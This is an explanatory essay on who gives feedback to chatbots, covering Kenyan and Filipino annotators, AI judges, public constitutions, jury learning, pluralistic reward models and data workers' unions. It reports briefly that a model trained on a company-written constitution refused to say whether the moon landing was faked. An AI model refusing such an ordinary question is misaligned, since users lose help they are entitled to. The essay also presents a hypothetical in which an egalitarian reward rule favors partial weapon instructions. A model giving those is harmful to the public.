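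Audits still need people because swapping the order of two answers can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not which answer is better. To determine that, the developer needs reliable human labels, ideally from annotators who can't see the AI's verdict, since people shown GPT-4's suggestions tended to agree with them. Outsiders can audit a judge only if they have access to both the model and its instructions.

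AI judges can also spare people from reading harmful material, which is probably their strongest advantage for safety work. If an AI judge labeled 100,000 passages like those OpenAI sent to Nairobi and people checked 1% of them, people would read 1,000. They would still read some harmful material because people have to make a few of the judgments and a model may refuse to process the worst passages. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* lists models' safety behavior as one reason judges sometimes fail to return a valid score.

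## Should the people who give feedback represent the people a model affects?

Annotators should represent the people a model affects when they make some judgments, but much of their work doesn't require it. The correct dose of a drug is the same whoever checks it, whereas people in different places may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about a religion. Coyne separates three jobs an annotator might be doing, which lead to different conclusions about what AI companies lose when they replace Kenyan, Indian or Filipino workers with American experts or AI.

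### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension account, annotators only apply the designers' judgment, so replacing them affects only quality and cost. A company should therefore switch to an American lawyer or an AI judge if either predicts the designers' verdicts better or more cheaply. This account fits OpenAI's use of contractors for InstructGPT. Coyne thinks worries about representation are misplaced on this account, because the best annotators may well be people who resemble the designers.

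On the evidence account, annotators know something the designers don't, such as a safe dose of a drug or what a community finds offensive. A company that replaces them can lose that knowledge. A doctor in Boston knows more about warfarin than a generalist annotator in Nairobi, but probably less about insults in Sheng, a Kenyan form of Swahili. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, give Sheng as an example of language that automated moderation is likely to handle badly. They argue that data workers' local knowledge could improve AI models.

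On the authority account, annotators' choices count because of whom the annotators represent, and the company follows those choices even when it disagrees. Coyne calls such a pool a "mini-legislature". Replacing it with experts would reduce legitimacy, however good the experts' judgment. To have this authority, the annotators must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company probably also has to agree to be bound by their choices. The outsourced workforces met neither condition, so replacing them does not remove any authority of this kind.

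A company can't combine extension with authority, because if it removes people for disagreeing with its researchers, those who remain can't speak for the public. Coyne recommends choosing an account for each kind of question and collecting the data separately. Designers can settle a chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge can judge facts, and community members can say what offends them. Politically controversial questions should go to a representative group of the public. He leaves open who should decide when these judgments conflict.

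### A joke about a saint

Suppose a user in Manila asks a chatbot for a comic sketch in which a saint stuck in traffic curses God. The chatbot can write it, write a milder version, or decline.

If the company's policy allows jokes about religion but forbids abuse of believers, annotators only have to apply it. A Filipino annotator, an American theologian and an AI judge should all allow the sketch, so replacing one with another shouldn't change the judgment if they are equally careful. But if the policy is to avoid whatever local users would find deeply offensive, applying it requires knowing what offends people in Manila. Coyne allows for such cases, in which the designers themselves prefer to follow someone else's standard.

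On the evidence account, the question is how Filipino Catholics would react. A Filipino annotator may have spent a lifetime among them. The theologian knows the doctrine, and the AI judge was trained on a great deal of text about Catholicism, some of it written by outsiders. The company could recover much of the knowledge lost without the annotator by surveying people in Manila, but it might not think to do so.

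Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session led to an experiment that let Claude call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved less in several tests. The participants advise the company but have no power to bind it. Clergy may also be more or less easily offended than their congregations.

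Suppose a survey then finds that 60% of Filipinos would be offended. This doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the sketch, because the user and many of the other 40% may want it to. On the authority account, a representative body would decide. But somebody first has to choose the public it represents, which could be the chatbot's Filipino users, all Filipinos, or Catholics anywhere who might see the sketch online. Even a representative body needs limits, because a majority could use its vote to silence atheists or a smaller religion.

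### Influence by accident

Outsourcing arguably gave poorer countries some unintended influence over chatbots. Companies hired people in lower-wage countries mainly to save money, and some of those people ended up judging answers for users everywhere. Moving the work to American experts and AI judges takes that influence away.

It was always haphazard. The table compares the 18 InstructGPT contractors whose nationalities OpenAI published with approximate shares of the world's population.

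| Nationality | Share of the 18 contractors | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% | 1.4% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% | 2% |
| American | 17% | 4% |
| Indian | 6% | 18% |
| Chinese | 0% | 17% |
| Kenyan | 0% | 0.7% |

The main objection is that people who follow a client's instructions have little influence to lose. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as writing "we are aligning to our preferences", and those researchers screened contractors partly for agreement with themselves. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites other researchers who relied on a "super group" of annotators because they agreed closely with experts. A Filipino annotator who passes this kind of screening may have been chosen for sharing the views of people in California.

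The objection is strong but incomplete, because instructions leave gaps. OpenAI's instructions didn't make clear whose idea of harm to apply, and some annotators probably used their own. In the earlier example, one annotator in five ignored a rule against threats, and a fifth of the difference between the two groups remained.

The workers lost some influence, but it was small and accidental, and the people they were supposed to represent couldn't see it. The loss of local knowledge is a better reason for concern. A company could replace that knowledge without keeping the old workforce. Several proposals go further and would deliberately give the public or the annotators a role.

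### Asking a representative sample

A developer can collect opinions from a sample chosen to resemble the public, as PRISM and Community Alignment partly did. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India and Kenya, each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is a matter of opinion, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

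OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into changes to the Model Spec and deferred or rejected others. Its internal reviewers considered risks that participants could not see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. Participants had judged each answer separately, so someone could approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety. These are good reasons for a review, but it also meant that OpenAI kept the final decision and used the public's judgments as evidence. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

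The samples from outside the United States were also small. About a third of all participants lived in the US, and the other 18 countries averaged roughly 37 people each. A random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and this study also excluded people who couldn't read English.

Strictly proportional representation wouldn't help Kenya much. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 7 Kenyans, 14 Filipinos, 42 Americans and nearly 180 Indians. Coyne distinguishes representation, which matches the population, from diversity, which includes a wide range of people whatever their share of the population. A developer who wants to know what a model gets wrong in Nairobi needs diversity, and will have to recruit far more than 7 Kenyans.

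Treating answers as votes also gives a person who clicked at random the same say as one who cared. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check whether answers reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them.

### A constitution written by the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public for principles instead of comparisons. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes. Software then sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

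score(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

If 95% of a large group and 40% of a group half its size support a statement, it has 77% support overall but scores only 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, which corresponds to roughly 85% support in both groups. Either group could therefore block a statement that most participants liked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to object that the process is a kind of majority rule. But the objection does apply to minorities too small or scattered to form a group. If 5% of each group opposes a rule and everyone else supports it, the rule scores 0.90 and passes.

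The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes and did as well as the other model at mathematics and language. It also explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

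The public's model matched Americans' political opinions less well than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than agree with them, so a model that represents their wishes needn't share their opinions.

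The researchers still made many of the decisions. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, cut 1,127 submissions to 275, and reworded the winning statements as instructions. Annotators also kept some influence, because the researchers trained both models on the same human feedback about helpfulness. The researchers didn't measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet done so for models trained this way.

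The method also works best on questions that are fairly easy. If 70% of one group and 20% of the other want the chatbot to write jokes like the one about the saint, the rule scores 0.14 and is excluded. The opposite rule would fail too, so the model's response would depend on its other principles and its training. A worldwide version would probably divide people into more groups and keep fewer rules, since 90% support in each of five groups gives a score of 0.59.

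Anthropic hasn't left its current constitution to such a vote. Askell and colleagues credit Amanda Askell with writing most of the text.

### Juries of predicted annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets a developer decide whose judgments count. The system learns how each annotator in a dataset tends to label comments. The developer sets the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or a set number of Black, white and Asian jurors. For each new comment, the system draws 100 juries with that makeup from the annotators, predicts how every juror would rate the comment, and takes the median verdict.

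The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for judging toxic comments, and 16 of the designs were usable. The original annotators were 74% white. The moderators made the share of non-white jurors 2.9 times as large, bringing it to about three-quarters. Their juries reversed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. Some of those reversals may have come from the new system's more accurate predictions of people's ratings rather than from who was on the jury. Running the system with the original mix of annotators would separate the two effects.

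Coyne classifies jury learning under the authority account. But it is doubtful that the jurors have authority, because they never see the comment and the developer chooses which groups are on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a group that matters or put racists on the jury. They propose publishing the jury's makeup so that outsiders can challenge it, as lawyers can challenge the removal of jurors in an American court.

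Jury learning also can't include jurors from a group if nobody like them labeled the data. If no Kenyans labeled the comments, for example, no jury can include a Kenyan. If some did, the developer could keep using predictions of their opinions long after ending their contract, so they would still influence the system without being paid again.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

Researchers have proposed alternatives to the standard reward model, which gives each answer a single score and so doesn't show how divided people are. Distributional preference learning, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it, gives each answer a range of scores. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models that disagree in about the same proportions as the annotators. If 60% of annotators would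 rather the chatbot declined to write the saint's sketch, about 60% of the reward models should favor declining. The researchers prove that a small set of models can be enough, and their method doesn't require information about which group each annotator belongs to.

A developer who keeps the disagreement between raters still has to decide what the chatbot should do. Suppose 60% of people are devout and 40% are secular, and they score the possible answers from 0 to 10.

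| Answer | Devout | Secular | Average | Less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the sketch | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Writes a milder one | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Declines | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |

A developer who maximizes the average gets a chatbot that declines. MaxMin-RLHF, which *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) calls egalitarian, prioritizes the least satisfied group and would produce the milder sketch. The developer could also train a separate chatbot from each reward model and let users choose. That would suit the user in Manila, but not a neighbor who is offended when the sketch spreads online.

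Looking after the least satisfied group can conflict with safety. Suppose 1% of annotators want working instructions for a weapon and the method recognizes them as a group. Refusing scores 10 with everyone else and 0 with them, while giving partial instructions scores 3 with both. Refusing has a much higher average score, but the egalitarian rule selects the partial instructions because their lowest score is higher. To prevent this, a developer would have to forbid some answers before counting anyone's preferences, and whoever decides which answers to forbid has more power than the annotators.

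There is also a technical problem, because comparisons alone can't show how widely scores for an answer vary. If one answer averages 1 point above another, doubling both that gap and the spread of scores leaves the share of people choosing it unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding rough labels such as good, normal and bad, which can come from an AI judge. If they do, the judge's biases enter the measure of human disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still teach the model a single acceptable answer.

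### Records of who annotated

Disclosure takes less work than any of these methods, and some of them depend on it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that finding the best single policy for groups that disagree may require knowing which group each annotator belongs to, information that developers often lack.

Silva wants companies to disclose which data-work services they use and under what conditions. A record useful for judging representation would also state each country's share of the comparisons, how the company selected and instructed annotators, and how it combined their answers. Listing only nationalities could mislead, because a company could advertise a pool from 50 countries after removing everyone who disagreed with its staff. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents annotators as independent while keeping control itself.

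Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and publishing details about annotators can also compromise their privacy. A table that lists only one annotator from Albania may identify that person to colleagues. Listing small groups by broad region and waiting to publish until a model has been out for some months would reduce both problems.

### What the workers ask for

Annotators' own demands are mainly about pay and conditions. The Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that the association was working with Kenyan ministries and a human rights organization to draft a code of conduct for employers. The code calls for fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. The association's vice president, Kanyugi,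 said the outsourcing firm CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts and better pay.

Such a code would improve workers' lives but wouldn't give them any say in how a chatbot behaves. It also applies to employers, whose clients can leave. Silva recounts that Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, a year after US workers on the project won their raise. Google cited efficiency, but other vendors may have concluded that raising pay could lose them clients. Higher pay also makes AI feedback more attractive, though AI is already so much cheaper that a raise may not change many decisions.

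Some demands concern the feedback itself. Kinyua wants to know whom she is working for and what the technology is meant to do, and says she might give better feedback if she knew. She contrasts her situation with that of a colleague who works for Tech for Animals, which explains its AI to him and includes him in decisions. On the evidence account, explaining the work to annotators would improve feedback with little effort, because a company that tells them nothing can't learn much from them beyond their clicks. Nondisclosure agreements make such explanations harder, and 404 Media reports that the association aims to end the harshest of these agreements.

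Workers are also organizing across borders. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United in late November. The network plans training, help with labor disputes and possibly a world congress in autumn 2027. Researchers have begun to include workers too. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025).

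Du and Okolo propose oversight boards of data workers and warn that boards without real power change little. A board could tell a developer that a guideline makes no sense in Nairobi, or that a model keeps misreading Sheng. It would have a much weaker claim to decide whether a chatbot should write the sketch about the saint, because annotators tend to be younger and better educated than the people around them, and nobody chose them to speak for the public.
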